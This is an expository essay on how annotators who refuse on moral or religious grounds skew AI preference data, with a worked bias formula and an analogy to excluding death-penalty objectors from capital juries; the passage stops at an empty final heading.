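# When people who object to a practice do not supply the training data: detecting and correcting the skew

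## How refusing to take part changes what a model learns

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn partly from human judgments. People compare a chatbot's answers, mark posts as offensive or harmless, or write the answer they would want to receive, and developers train a model to reproduce the patterns in these responses. People who supply this material for training or testing are called annotators. A label is a recorded judgment about an item, such as "offensive" or "answer A is better". A demonstration is an example of behaviour for the model to imitate, such as a written answer or a clinician's recorded decision.

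Some people who could annotate training data refuse to. Their refusals matter most when the data concerns a contested practice, meaning one that the law or an institution allows but that a sizeable group rejects on moral or religious grounds, such as assisted dying in the countries that allow it. If people who reject assisted dying decline to rate answers about it, the ratings come from people who accept it, and a model trained on them may present one group's values as the general view. Researchers have hardly studied conscience-based refusal among annotators directly, but survey researchers have studied the statistics of refusal for decades, and their basic results apply here with little change.

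### From judgments to behaviour

In the simplest case, a model guesses the label for each item, and training adjusts the model to bring its guesses closer to the annotators' labels. After enough items, the model labels new ones roughly as its annotators would have. The procedure does not separate facts about an item from habits of the people who labelled it. Training on demonstrations works in much the same way. It makes the example answers more probable but does not do the same for answers that nobody wrote.

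Chatbots go through a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

1. Developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on demonstrations, until it answers questions.
2. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
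3. The chatbot writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started.

The reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), where *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the answers' scores. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices in the data. If 50% of annotators pick A, the scores end up equal, and if 60% do, A's score settles about 0.4 above B's. Someone who made no choice is not included in this calculation.

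In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert writes that AI-generated answers have largely replaced human-written demonstrations, but that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Having a large language model (LLM) do the labelling may not remove the skew. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) notes that an LLM aggregates a great deal of training data and may have the same biases as a pool of annotators.

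In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the make-up of the annotators affects the finished model. They used 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers on gender-related subjects, from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They trained separate copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black raters. Copies trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. The effects are modest, and another AI model did the scoring, though it agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The results are direct evidence that the choice of raters affects the model,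 but only indirect evidence about objectors, because the groups were demographic and everyone in them had agreed to take part.

### Why people decline

A decliner is anyone who receives an invitation and refuses, skips or leaves the work, for any reason. An objector is a decliner whose reason is moral or religious. A participant is someone who takes part and whose judgments enter the data. Whether the decliners' absence does harm depends on whether they would have judged differently from the participants, and on the target population, the people whose judgment the developers want the labels to represent.

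Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) write in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that selection bias arises when a person's propensity to do the work correlates with their propensity to assign a given label. In their example, a keen cyclist who resents drivers for parking in bike lanes is more likely to accept a job labelling possible bike-lane violations, and more likely to see a violation where others see none. The researchers suspect that RLHF is more exposed to this bias than older labelling work, because choosing the better of two answers is a matter of opinion, while telling cats from dogs mostly is not.

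Low pay may lead someone to turn down a job rating chatbot answers about assisted dying, and that refusal gives no hint of their opinion on the subject. Such refusals are probably common, since many crowdworkers earn less than the minimum wage (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*). These refusals reduce the amount of data without skewing it, unless low pay drives off an age group or a profession that also sees the subject differently. Similarly, reluctance to give a platform one's personal details has no obvious connection with views on end-of-life care, although people with an unpopular opinion may have more to fear from disclosure. Distrust of the employer would skew ratings of answers about AI companies a good deal, but would probably have little effect on ratings of answers about hospices.

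When people refuse to take part because the material distresses them, the effect on the data is harder to predict. A person who watched a parent die in pain may not want to read about assisted dying, and might favour or oppose it. If such people would have approved of the answers at the same rate as everyone else, their absence does not change the average. The link between distress and opinion looks closer for hate speech, because the people most upset by a post may also be the quickest to call it harmful.

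People who refuse to take part on moral or religious grounds act on the same conviction that would have shaped their labels. Someone who regards assisted dying as killing, and will not help build a system that discusses it, would presumably have marked down an answer explaining how to apply. Research on capital juries is relevant to this presumption because courts exclude some opponents of the death penalty from these juries. The presumption may not hold for every item, since an objector might still rate a plain statement of the law as accurate. Annotators also work from written guidelines, and who they are matters less the more closely they follow the guidelines. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional crowdworkers follow such instructions or their own values.

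Some views are missing from training data even though nobody refused to take part. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes preference labels as the product of managed systems, often crowdwork or contract work, where workforce selection, qualification filters and pay all affect quality. The absence of people who are filtered out or never recruited can skew the data in the same way as refusal.

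### The size of the skew

Let *d* be the share of invited people who decline, *P* the participants' average judgment, and *D* the average judgment the decliners would have given. Everyone's average is (1 − *d*)*P* + *dD*. Subtracting that from the participants' average leaves:

*P* − [(1 − *d*)*P* + *dD*] = *d*(*P* − *D*)

The skew equals the share of people who decline multiplied by the gap between them and the people who take part. If either is zero, there is no skew.

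Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive the same result for surveys and illustrate it with hypothetical spending on clothes. Respondents report an average of $201 a quarter. If 5% of the sample is missing and would have reported an average of $228, the survey average is $1.35 too low. If the missing 5% would have averaged $501, the error is $15. With 40% missing, the two errors become $10.80 and $120. A small group of very different people can therefore bias the average more than a large group of fairly similar ones. Evidence from real surveys supports this. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the share of people missing and the measured bias. A high participation rate among annotators is some comfort, but it limits only the share who are missing, not how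 much they differ from those who take part.

Suppose a developer invites 1,000 people, who together make up the target population, to rate chatbot answers about assisted dying, and 200 decline on principle. The 800 participants approve of a certain answer 60% of the time, and the 200 decliners would have approved of it 20% of the time. The true approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. The developer measures 60%, so the skew is 8 percentage points. The formula gives the same result, 0.2 × (60 − 20) = 8.

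"True" here means only what all 1,000 people would have said. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks that have one correct label from tasks on which the correct label may differ between annotators. Deciding whether to approve of an answer about assisted dying is surely the second kind. The paper also separates an annotator's stable tendencies from passing noise such as tiredness or distraction. Noise averages out over many ratings, but a stable tendency averages out only if people with the opposite tendency also take part, so more data does not correct the skew. If the developer invited 100,000 people and a fifth of them declined on the same grounds, the estimate would be steadier but still 60%, 8 points from the true figure.

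Participation can also vary from item to item, as when an annotator rates most of a batch but skips a few items. Groves and Couper describe nonresponse this way, as a weighted coin flip for each person. The skew is then the covariance between the chance of taking part and the judgment, divided by the average chance of taking part. In the example, that is 0.064 / 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 points again.

Participants approve of a second answer in the same batch 55% of the time, and decliners would have approved of it 20% of the time, so the true figure is 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%. The skew is 7 points, slightly smaller than for the first answer, but it moves the approval rate from below 50% to above it. Developers often reduce many ratings to one label by majority vote, and here the label is "approve" when the full group would have voted "disapprove". The first answer gets the same label with or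 without the decliners, so its label doesn't reflect the 8-point skew. In general, the label flips when the skew is larger than the participants' margin over 50%.

How often real majority labels are close enough to flip depends on the data. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority judgment on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators had not refused to take part, so the figure doesn't estimate how many labels objectors would change. It does suggest that many majority labels depend on who is in the annotator pool.

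RLHF can enlarge a small skew even when raters' preferences are never put to a vote. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that when a share *p* of raters prefers one of two answers, the ideal end point of training gives that answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times *p*^(1/β). Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model is at first equally likely to give either answer. An answer that 80% of raters prefer would then appear in 99.9999% of outputs. If the percentages for the second answer described such a choice, support of 55% would put that answer in about 88% of outputs, while the true 48% would put it in about 31%. Actual training only approximates this ideal. Slocum and colleagues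 also grant that some exaggeration of the majority is useful where disagreement is only error, but that defence is weak when the minority sincerely disagrees.

The reward model uses only differences between scores, so if objectors would have marked down every answer about assisted dying by the same amount, their absence does not change how those answers rank. Their absence skews the ranking when they would have marked down answers by different amounts, for instance one that explains how to apply and one that dwells on palliative care.

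### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether anyone can correct the skew using the participants' data depends on why the other judgments are missing. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains the types of missing data with blood pressure readings. Readings are missing completely at random if the patients without one are a random subset of all patients. They are missing at random, a confusing name, if patients with and without a reading differ, but other recorded facts such as age and heart disease account for the whole difference. They are missing not at random if a difference remains among patients who are alike in everything on record. This is likely with body weight, since a doctor is more inclined to weigh a patient who looks overweight, and whether a weight is recorded therefore depends on the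 weight itself.

The figures for the first answer were 60% and 52%. Suppose the developer knows which of the 1,000 people are religiously observant. There are 360 of them, including all 200 who declined. Two hypothetical patterns fit the totals equally well.

| | People | Approval, missing at random | Approval, missing not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observant participants | 160 | 20% | 40% |
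| Observant decliners | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| Other participants | 640 | 70% | 65% |
| All participants | 800 | 60% | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 52% | 52% |
| Estimate after adjusting for observance | | 52% | 56% |

In the missing-at-random column, observant people approve at the same rate whether or not they take part. The developer can therefore use weights to let the 160 judgments it has from them stand in for all 360, which recovers the true 52%. In the other column, the observant people who agreed to do the work are more accepting than those who refused. The same adjustment gives 56% and removes only half of the skew. The developer can't detect this error because the 200 judgments that would reveal it are missing. Bhaskaran and Smeeth state that no test on the data in hand can show that values are missing at random. The developer must either justify that assumption with outside knowledge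 or settle for bounds on the answer.

Adjusting survey results by demographic group corrects some skews but not others. In the 2005 National Household Education Survey, women responded more than men, and adjusting by sex resolved the problem, according to the National Research Council. In estimates of volunteering in the United States, the usual adjustments cannot correct the excess of volunteers, because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, even within demographic groups. Refusal on principle looks more like the volunteering case, since objectors stay away because of the same opinion their labels would have recorded.

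## Deciding whose judgment the labels should represent

The same labels can be more or less skewed depending on the target population. In the assisted-dying example, the target was everyone the developer invited, and the skew was 8 percentage points. If the developer had wanted only the opinion of people who accept assisted dying, and the 800 participants were those people, the measured 60% would have been correct and the 200 refusals would not have skewed it. If the developer had wanted the opinion of a country where 40% of adults think as the decliners do, the true figure would have been 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, and the skew 16 points.

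The developer therefore has to choose the target population before recruiting annotators or correcting the data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends using a census or a good survey to weight annotators so that they match a population on characteristics that affect their labels. This is possible only after the developer has named the population. Yet *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes crowdsourcing as a system that treats annotators as interchangeable and picks them for past accuracy, speed and agreement with one another.

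Agreement among annotators is a poor substitute for deciding whose judgment the labels should represent. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that annotation is a form of measurement, so a team should define the concept it wants to measure, design the task around that definition, and check the results for reliability (whether repeating the task would give the same labels) and validity (whether the labels capture the concept). Agreement is some evidence of reliability, but annotators who share a mistaken assumption will also agree. Agreement can even rise when objectors leave. Two people drawn at random from all 1,000 would give the same verdict on the answer about 50% of the time, compared with 52% for two participants, so a team that tracked only agreement would conclude that quality had improved slightly.

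Developers who take a majority vote of whoever turns up are also choosing whose judgment the labels represent, but without stating it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, place labelling tasks on a spectrum from "democratic" to "expert-driven". For example, people with medical training should label tasks that need medical knowledge, and the whole community should take part in setting its norms. They advise developers to pick a point on the spectrum openly, so that others can contest it.

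### Three roles for annotators

How to classify a task depends on why the developer wants human judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons, called extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, annotators stand in for a system's designers, who have no time to judge every case. A good annotator gives the answer the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule any label they think is wrong. OpenAI described the annotation for its InstructGPT model in similar terms, and screened annotators partly by their agreement with its researchers. Coyne calls concerns about representation "misplaced" under this model. If the designers accept assisted dying, the absence of annotators who reject it is not a fault unless the designers want to follow the public's view. The designers also keep full responsibility for the result. A company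 that trains a chatbot on its own view of assisted dying can't then present that view as the public's.

Under the evidence model, annotators help the designers find something out, and how much objectors matter depends on what that is. If it is a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, such as whether a dose of medication is correct, annotators need knowledge, and the absence of objectors is a problem only if they know things the others don't or tend to make different mistakes. Coyne adds that people in different social positions notice different harms, so a developer who wants to find harms needs a wide range of annotators, though the mix need not match the population. A few well-informed objectors might be enough.

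The designers may instead want evidence of what a community believes, for instance whether people find a phrase offensive. The labels then serve as an opinion poll, and missing objectors skew it by the amount the formula gives. Some annotators may be good judges of what other people think, and a developer could ask them to predict the objectors' answers. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how well the annotators know the objectors.

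Under the authority model, annotators act as a sort of "mini-legislature" that decides how the system should behave. Their judgments bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not the judgments are correct. Coyne thinks annotators could have this standing only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the designers consent to be bound. If a fifth of those selected refuse on principle, the group is no longer representative, and its claim to decide weakens even if the objectors' votes would not have changed the outcome. A person who won't help to build a chatbot may still want a say in how it treats dying people, but the invitation offered that say only to people who would help build it. This makes the objectors different from citizens who stay at home on election day, even though both had a chance to take part.

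A project that does not choose between these models can easily undermine its own aims. For example, selecting annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that the authority model needs. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. This costs more and does not settle how to weigh the dimensions against each other. When the practice is contested, people also disagree about which dimensions an objector is able to judge.

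### Can objectors judge a practice they reject?

One argument for leaving objectors out draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981) defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence and its own "internal" goods. These are goods that people can get only through that activity, unlike money, which they can get in other ways. Chess is a practice in this sense, but tic-tac-toe is not. Kazakov (2021), in *Exclusion and Legitimacy*, explains that on this view people must take part in a practice to adequately recognise its internal goods. His example is a dozen electric guitars of the same design, which look much alike but differ greatly in quality. By extension, someone who rejects a practice outright can't say which instance of it was done well. For example, someone who rejects assisted dying will call any two answers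 about how to apply for it wrong, without being able to say which is better.

The argument proves less than its supporters need, because it makes experience the qualification for judging, and most people who accept assisted dying have no experience of it. Applied consistently, it would disqualify nearly all of the 800 participants but admit a doctor who had assisted several deaths and then come to reject the practice. The argument also depends on what counts as a practice. MacIntyre includes farming and architecture, but not planting turnips or bricklaying. By that standard, assisted dying looks more like one procedure within medicine. A palliative-care doctor who would never take part in it has still spent a career learning to tell whether a patient understands a prognosis and whether their pain has been treated properly.

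People can also judge by a standard they do not hold. In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) discusses two examples from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A Catholic who is an expert in Rabbinical law tells an Orthodox Jewish friend what that law requires of him, and a meat-eater warns a vegetarian friend, "You should not eat this dish." Neither speaker accepts the rule. On McBride's analysis, the listener ought to make a conditional true, namely that if he intends to live by these rules, he does this. He can comply by following the advice or by giving up the rules, so the speaker hasn't endorsed them. An objector to assisted dying could likewise say that if a clinic is going to assist deaths under this law, it ought to have sought a second opinion in this case.

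These examples show that detached judgment is possible, but objectors may not manage it. The Catholic friend is an expert, unlike most annotators. McBride also notes that working out what Rabbinical law requires may call for moral judgment, which the adviser's own convictions could influence. Some objectors will mark every case as wrong whatever its details, and the argument for excluding them is right. American courts similarly exclude from capital juries people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them from judging guilt fairly. But condemning every answer equally doesn't change how a reward model ranks the answers, and a developer can detect the pattern from the labels. Developers therefore don't need to exclude all objectors in advance on the assumption that they would behave this way.

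The argument for including objectors is that their convictions affect much more than their verdict on the practice. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto report surveying more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching teenagers about condoms. On all four, the more immoral people thought a policy was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more harm they expected from it. People might have condemned the policies because they expected them to fail, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Participants read an essay that called the death penalty inherently right or inherently wrong and did not mention its effects. The essays changed participants' moral views and their beliefs about whether executions deter crime and how often innocent people are executed.

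The participants in those studies were not labelling data, but they answered the kind of factual question that annotators answer. A closer case comes from psychiatrists, who assess whether patients asking for an assisted death have the mental capacity to decide. Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying* gives figures that the psychiatrist John Peteet presented at a conference. Among psychiatrists who think assisted dying is never ethical, 68% said that a patient with dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting and usually milder form of depression, is automatically incompetent to choose it, compared with 21% of those who think it is sometimes or always ethical. Suppose a third of the psychiatrists in a target population think assisted dying is never ethical, and all of them decline to label cases. If the population's views matched these figures, the labels would show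 21% support for automatic incompetence, when the share among all its psychiatrists was about 37%.

The absence of objectors therefore changes answers about facts, risks and borderline patients, but including them does not necessarily make the answers more accurate. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the essay in favour of the death penalty also shifted factual beliefs, so people who accept a practice are open to the same distortion in the opposite direction. Averaging two slanted groups gives the correct answer only if their errors cancel. Where records can settle a fact, such as how often a drug causes complications, the developer should use them. Where nothing can settle the question, such as how much depression is compatible with a free choice, the disagreement among qualified people is the finding, and labels from one side would hide it.

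### Two questions and two target populations

Much of the dispute comes from asking annotators two questions as if they were one. An annotator asked "Do you approve of this answer?" may judge assisted dying as well as the answer. It helps to separate a permission question, "should this be done at all?", from a handling question, "given that it is done, was this case handled properly?", and to choose a target population for each.

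The earlier figures show the benefit of separating the permission question from the handling question. Of the 200 decliners, 160 would have disapproved of the chatbot's answer. Suppose 120 of them would disapprove of any answer that explained how to apply, the other 40 would object only that this one left out palliative care, and everyone else accepts that a chatbot may explain the procedure. On the permission question, all of the participants would say yes, compared with 88% of the full 1,000, so the skew is 12 points. On the handling question, if the 120 could put their objection aside and approve at the participants' rate of 60%, the full group's figure would be 59.2%, and the skew would be less than 1 point. If none of them could, the skew would stay at 8 points. Separating the questions shows where the skew lies, and it reduces the skew in handling labels to the extent that objectors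 can put their objection aside.

Developers should ask annotators each question directly rather than infer one answer from another. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with invented rules such as a school meal policy. Some annotators said only whether a meal had certain features, such as a high sugar content, and the researchers counted any listed feature as a violation. Others saw the policy and said whether the meal broke it, and they found fewer violations. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and for a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and under 8 points for office clothing and online comments. Models trained on the feature labels found too many violations. Developers therefore can't ask objectors only for neutral facts and infer from them whether someone handled a case properly.

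The table applies the two questions to a chatbot, a social media platform that moderates hunting photographs, and a medical model that helps review requests for assisted dying.

| | Permission question | Target population | Handling question | Target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Should it explain how to apply for an assisted death? | Adults in the country it serves | Is this explanation accurate and complete? | People who know the law or end-of-life care, whatever their view of assisted dying |
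| Moderation | Should the platform allow photographs of animals that hunters have killed? | The platform's users | Does this photograph break the rule against gratuitous cruelty? | The platform's users, including hunters and opponents of hunting |
| Medicine | Should patients with a psychiatric illness have access to assisted dying? | Citizens, through their legislature | Did this patient have the capacity to decide? | All psychiatrists qualified to assess capacity |

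The permission question for the chatbot resembles one that Coyne assigns to the authority model: whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy or refuse. Objectors belong in the population whose judgment the labels represent, because the dispute is about their view. Under the extension model, the company could instead decide for itself, provided it says so. Either way, the permission labels should be kept separate from the accuracy labels, because a high accuracy score is not evidence that the public wants the chatbot to give the explanation.

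In the moderation case, people on both sides of the permission question can help judge handling. Hunters know what an ordinary kill looks like, and opponents may notice suffering that hunters have stopped seeing. Community standards partly determine what counts as gratuitous, so the developer should record the share of users who see a violation, not just the majority's verdict. If opponents of hunting refuse to look at the photographs, the labels represent the platform's more tolerant users, and the developer should say so. Some objectors will regard answering even the handling question as complicity, and rewording the task may not persuade them to take part.

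The medical case shows why labels should not be meant to represent only the people willing to do the work. *Belgian psychiatrists’ attitudes towards, and readiness to engage in, euthanasia assessment procedures* found that most of the psychiatrists surveyed wanted euthanasia to remain legal for adults with psychiatric conditions, and almost a third opposed it. Only a minority were willing to take an active part, which the study attributes to the difficulty of the decision. Labels from that minority would leave out many psychiatrists who accept the practice as well as those who reject it. Belgian law already settles whether euthanasia is allowed, but all of these psychiatrists may have a professional opinion on whether a particular patient was able to choose.

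## What capital juries show about excluding objectors

Belgian psychiatrists can decline to assess requests for euthanasia, but in American death-penalty trials the court removes the objectors. Before the trial, prospective jurors answer questions about capital punishment, and the judge dismisses those who could never vote for an execution. Lawyers call this death qualification, and it is the best-studied case of removing people from a judging panel because of their conscience. Researchers can recruit the kind of people whom courts dismiss and ask them for a verdict. This provides data on how the absent people would have judged, which is usually missing when people refuse to annotate.

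### Why objectors lose their vote on guilt

A capital trial usually has two stages. The jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty and then, if it convicts, chooses between death and prison. Someone who would never vote for death can't serve in the second stage. Most states with the death penalty use the same jury for both stages, so this person is also excluded from deciding guilt. The objection concerns a permission question, whether the state should execute anyone, but the exclusion also affects who answers something closer to a handling question, whether the evidence proves the charge.

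Until 1968, courts could dismiss any prospective juror with scruples about the death penalty. In *Witherspoon v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court limited dismissal to those who would vote against death whatever the evidence or whose opposition would stop them from judging guilt fairly. The dispute is about objectors who would never vote for death but can judge guilt fairly, since hardly anyone defends seating jurors who can't.

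Fitzgerald and Ellsworth (1984), in *Due Process vs. Crime Control*, estimated how many people could judge guilt fairly in a capital case but would never vote for death. In April 1979 a polling firm telephoned random numbers in Alameda County, California, and interviewed 811 people eligible for jury service. The researchers set aside those who said they could not be fair about guilt. Of the 717 who remained, 17.2% would never vote for death.

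The interviewers also asked 13 questions about crime and the courts. On 11 of them, objectors differed significantly from the people courts would permit to serve. Sixty-three percent of objectors and 44% of permitted jurors agreed that it is better to let some guilty people go free than to risk convicting an innocent one. Another question described a confession that had appeared in the news but not in the trial. Even though the judge in the question had ordered them to consider only the trial evidence, 40% of objectors and 51% of permitted jurors said they would take the confession into account. The gaps were about as large on questions asked before any mention of the death penalty, so people were not simply keeping their answers consistent with a view they had just stated.

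The permitted jurors were more suspicious of defence lawyers than of prosecutors, so they were not a neutral baseline for judging the objectors. Among permitted jurors, 39% strongly agreed that defence lawyers need careful watching, while 24% strongly agreed about prosecutors. Among objectors, the figure was 21% for both.

### Verdicts in mock trials

People with different attitudes may still reach the same verdict. To test whether they do, Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, asked 288 adults to judge a case. Most had answered a newspaper advertisement, and each was paid $10. The researchers had first screened volunteers by telephone, using the courts' questions, and turned away anyone who could not be fair about guilt. Of the 288 who remained, 258 would have been allowed on a capital jury and 30 would have been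 excluded for their objections to the death penalty.

All of them watched a two-and-a-half-hour film that re-enacted a real trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar after a quarrel earlier that day, and claimed that the man had come at him with a razor and run onto the knife. Participants could choose first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or not guilty. On a private first ballot, 77.9% of permitted jurors and 53.3% of objectors found him guilty of one of the three offences.

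Most participants then deliberated for an hour in juries of twelve. The analysis covers nine juries without objectors and ten with two to four each. After deliberating, 13.7% of permitted jurors and 34.5% of objectors voted not guilty. Both groups moved towards conviction, but the gap between them shrank only from about 25 percentage points to 21, even though objectors were outnumbered in every jury that included them.

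The two groups said they needed almost exactly the same certainty to convict, about 86%, but they differed in how much they believed the prosecution's witnesses. On a seven-point believability scale, permitted jurors gave the police eyewitness 5.5 and objectors gave 4.2. A companion study with a more sensitive measure also found a difference in the standard of proof, so the objectors' doubts about witnesses may be only part of the explanation.

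*New Data on the Effect of a Death Qualified Jury* (Jurow, 1971) reports an earlier experiment in which 211 employees of the Sperry Rand corporation listened to recordings of two simulated murder trials. Cowan and colleagues regrouped the results to compare objectors with everyone else. The last column below shows the skew formula applied to each result, using the 17.2% from Alameda County as the share of people missing.

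| Mock trial | Permitted jurors voting guilty | Objectors voting guilty | Gap (points) | Skew (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurow, robbery and murder | 44.7% | 33.3% | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Jurow, rape and murder | 60.0% | 42.9% | 17.1 | 2.9 |
| Cowan and colleagues, first ballot | 77.9% | 53.3% | 24.6 | 4.2 |
| Cowan and colleagues, after deliberation | 86.3% | 65.5% | 20.8 | 3.6 |

In Jurow's second case, for example, 17.2% of a 17.1-point gap is about 3 points. With objectors included, the guilty vote would have been about 57% rather than 60%.

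Each row combines two samples that were not designed to be used together. The share of objectors comes from a random sample of one Californian county, while Jurow's gaps come from volunteers at one company, 99% of them white and 80% male. Jurow also did not exclude people who could not judge guilt fairly, which probably widened the gaps. Only about a tenth of the volunteers, some 21 people, were objectors, so one changed vote would have moved the objectors' figure by almost 5 points. The result from Cowan and colleagues depends on 30 objectors, and with the usual margin of error, the true first-ballot gap could be anywhere from about 6 to 43 points.

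The direction of the difference is much better established than its size. In 1971 the Harris polling firm gave 2,068 American adults written descriptions of four cases, including a car theft and an assault on a police officer. People who could never vote for the death penalty chose "guilty" less often in all four, even in the car theft, which did not carry the death penalty.

### When a few points matter

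A 3-point shift rarely changes the majority in a large group, and in neither of Jurow's cases would it have moved the guilty vote across 50%. It matters more in a small group, where chance decides many close votes. If 57% of a population would vote guilty, a majority of five people picked at random will vote guilty about 63% of the time. If 60% would, the majority will vote guilty about 68% of the time, so a 3-point skew in individual votes becomes a 5-point skew in the panel's decisions.

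A rule of unanimity magnifies the shift further. On the first ballot in the filmed trial, about 73.7% would have voted guilty with objectors in their usual proportion, compared with 77.9% without them. If twelve people voted independently at these rates, the chance that all twelve would vote guilty would be 2.6% with objectors in the pool and 5.0% without them, nearly double. Real jurors talk and change their minds, so these figures are not predictions of verdicts. But if courts let objectors serve, about nine in ten juries drawn at random would include at least one at Alameda County's rate, and a single juror can block a unanimous verdict.

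Developers who keep only the items on which every annotator agrees apply the same strict rule. The absence of objectors could then affect which items enter the training data more than it affects the average label.

### What the remaining jurors lose

Excluding objectors may also make the other jurors remember the evidence less accurately. After deliberating, participants in the study by Cowan and colleagues answered 14 questions about the evidence, such as whether the doctor could tell if the victim had run onto the knife. Members of mixed juries answered an average of 9.18 correctly, compared with 8.54 for members of juries without objectors. Objectors did not remember significantly more than other people, and the permitted jurors scored higher on mixed juries than on juries without objectors, so the difference did not come from adding people with better memories. Cowan and colleagues suggest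 that jurors correct one another's errors more often when they disagree.

The difference is about two-thirds of a question, and the researchers advise caution until someone replicates it. The comparison also counted jurors individually, although members of the same jury heard the same discussion, so the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. On a separate test of the judge's instructions, mixed juries did no better. The researchers had the impression that jurors argued readily about what had happened but seldom challenged a confident juror who got the law wrong.

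Members of the mixed juries remembered more, but they were less likely to consider their jury fair and somewhat less likely to think it had brought out the facts. A team that judged the juries by their members' satisfaction would have preferred the ones that remembered less.

### The Supreme Court's objections

The research reached the U.S. Supreme Court in the case of Ardia McCree, whom an Arkansas jury had convicted of murder after the judge dismissed eight prospective jurors who objected to the death penalty. Two lower courts accepted that juries selected this way were more likely to convict. The Supreme Court ruled against McCree six to three in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986).

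The majority criticised the studies before it turned to the law. McCree had submitted 15, of which it thought only six dealt with verdicts on guilt. Three of the six had already failed to convince the Court in 1968. In the other three, participants were not sworn jurors deciding a real defendant's case, and two of those studies included no deliberation. Only the study by Cowan and colleagues had identified people unable to judge guilt fairly, an important step because, by the Court's count, they made up 37% of the objectors in that study. None of the studies could be used to predict how far the presence of objectors would have altered a jury's verdict.

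Thompson (1989), a co-author of the filmed-trial study, answered these points in *Death Qualification After Wainwright v. Witt and Lockhart v. McCree*. He argues that the Court dismissed each study for its own weakness and ignored that other studies did not share it. In 1968 the Court had seen only preliminary versions of the three early studies, and later work had repeated their findings. Three more studies had also excluded people who couldn't judge guilt fairly, with consistent results. The legal scholar Hans Zeisel had studied real jurors, asking people who had served on felony juries in Chicago and New York how they voted on the first ballot. To control for the strength of the evidence, he compared jurors whose juries had split in the same way, such as seven to five. Jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often in 10 of the 11 comparisons.

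Thompson's reply is convincing about the direction of the effect, but the Court's point about verdicts is harder to answer. None of the mock juries in the filmed-trial study reached a verdict within the hour, and Thompson accepts that juries with and without objectors may differ less than individual objectors and permitted jurors do. The evidence is therefore stronger on how individuals vote than on how many defendants would have gone free.

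Despite these criticisms, the majority assumed for the sake of argument that death qualification makes juries somewhat more prone to convict, and upheld the practice anyway. In its view, a jury is impartial if each member will conscientiously apply the law and find the facts, whatever the jury's mix of opinions. It reasoned that the same twelve people could have ended up on McCree's jury by chance, and nobody would then have called it biased. Thompson replies that the complaint concerned such juries as a class, just as men are taller than women as a group even though some women are as tall as men.

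The Court's view has some appeal when the question is whether one defendant had a fair hearing. It doesn't help a developer who wants to measure the mix of opinions in a population. If objectors are missing, the average can be wrong even when every annotator is honest and careful.

California courts also dismissed people who would always vote for the death penalty, and in 1980 the state's supreme court suggested that removing them might offset the loss of objectors. Later surveys found that only about 1% of people belonged to this group, compared with estimates of 11% to 17% for objectors. A rule that excludes both extremes can therefore still remove far more people from one side.

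### Research since the ruling

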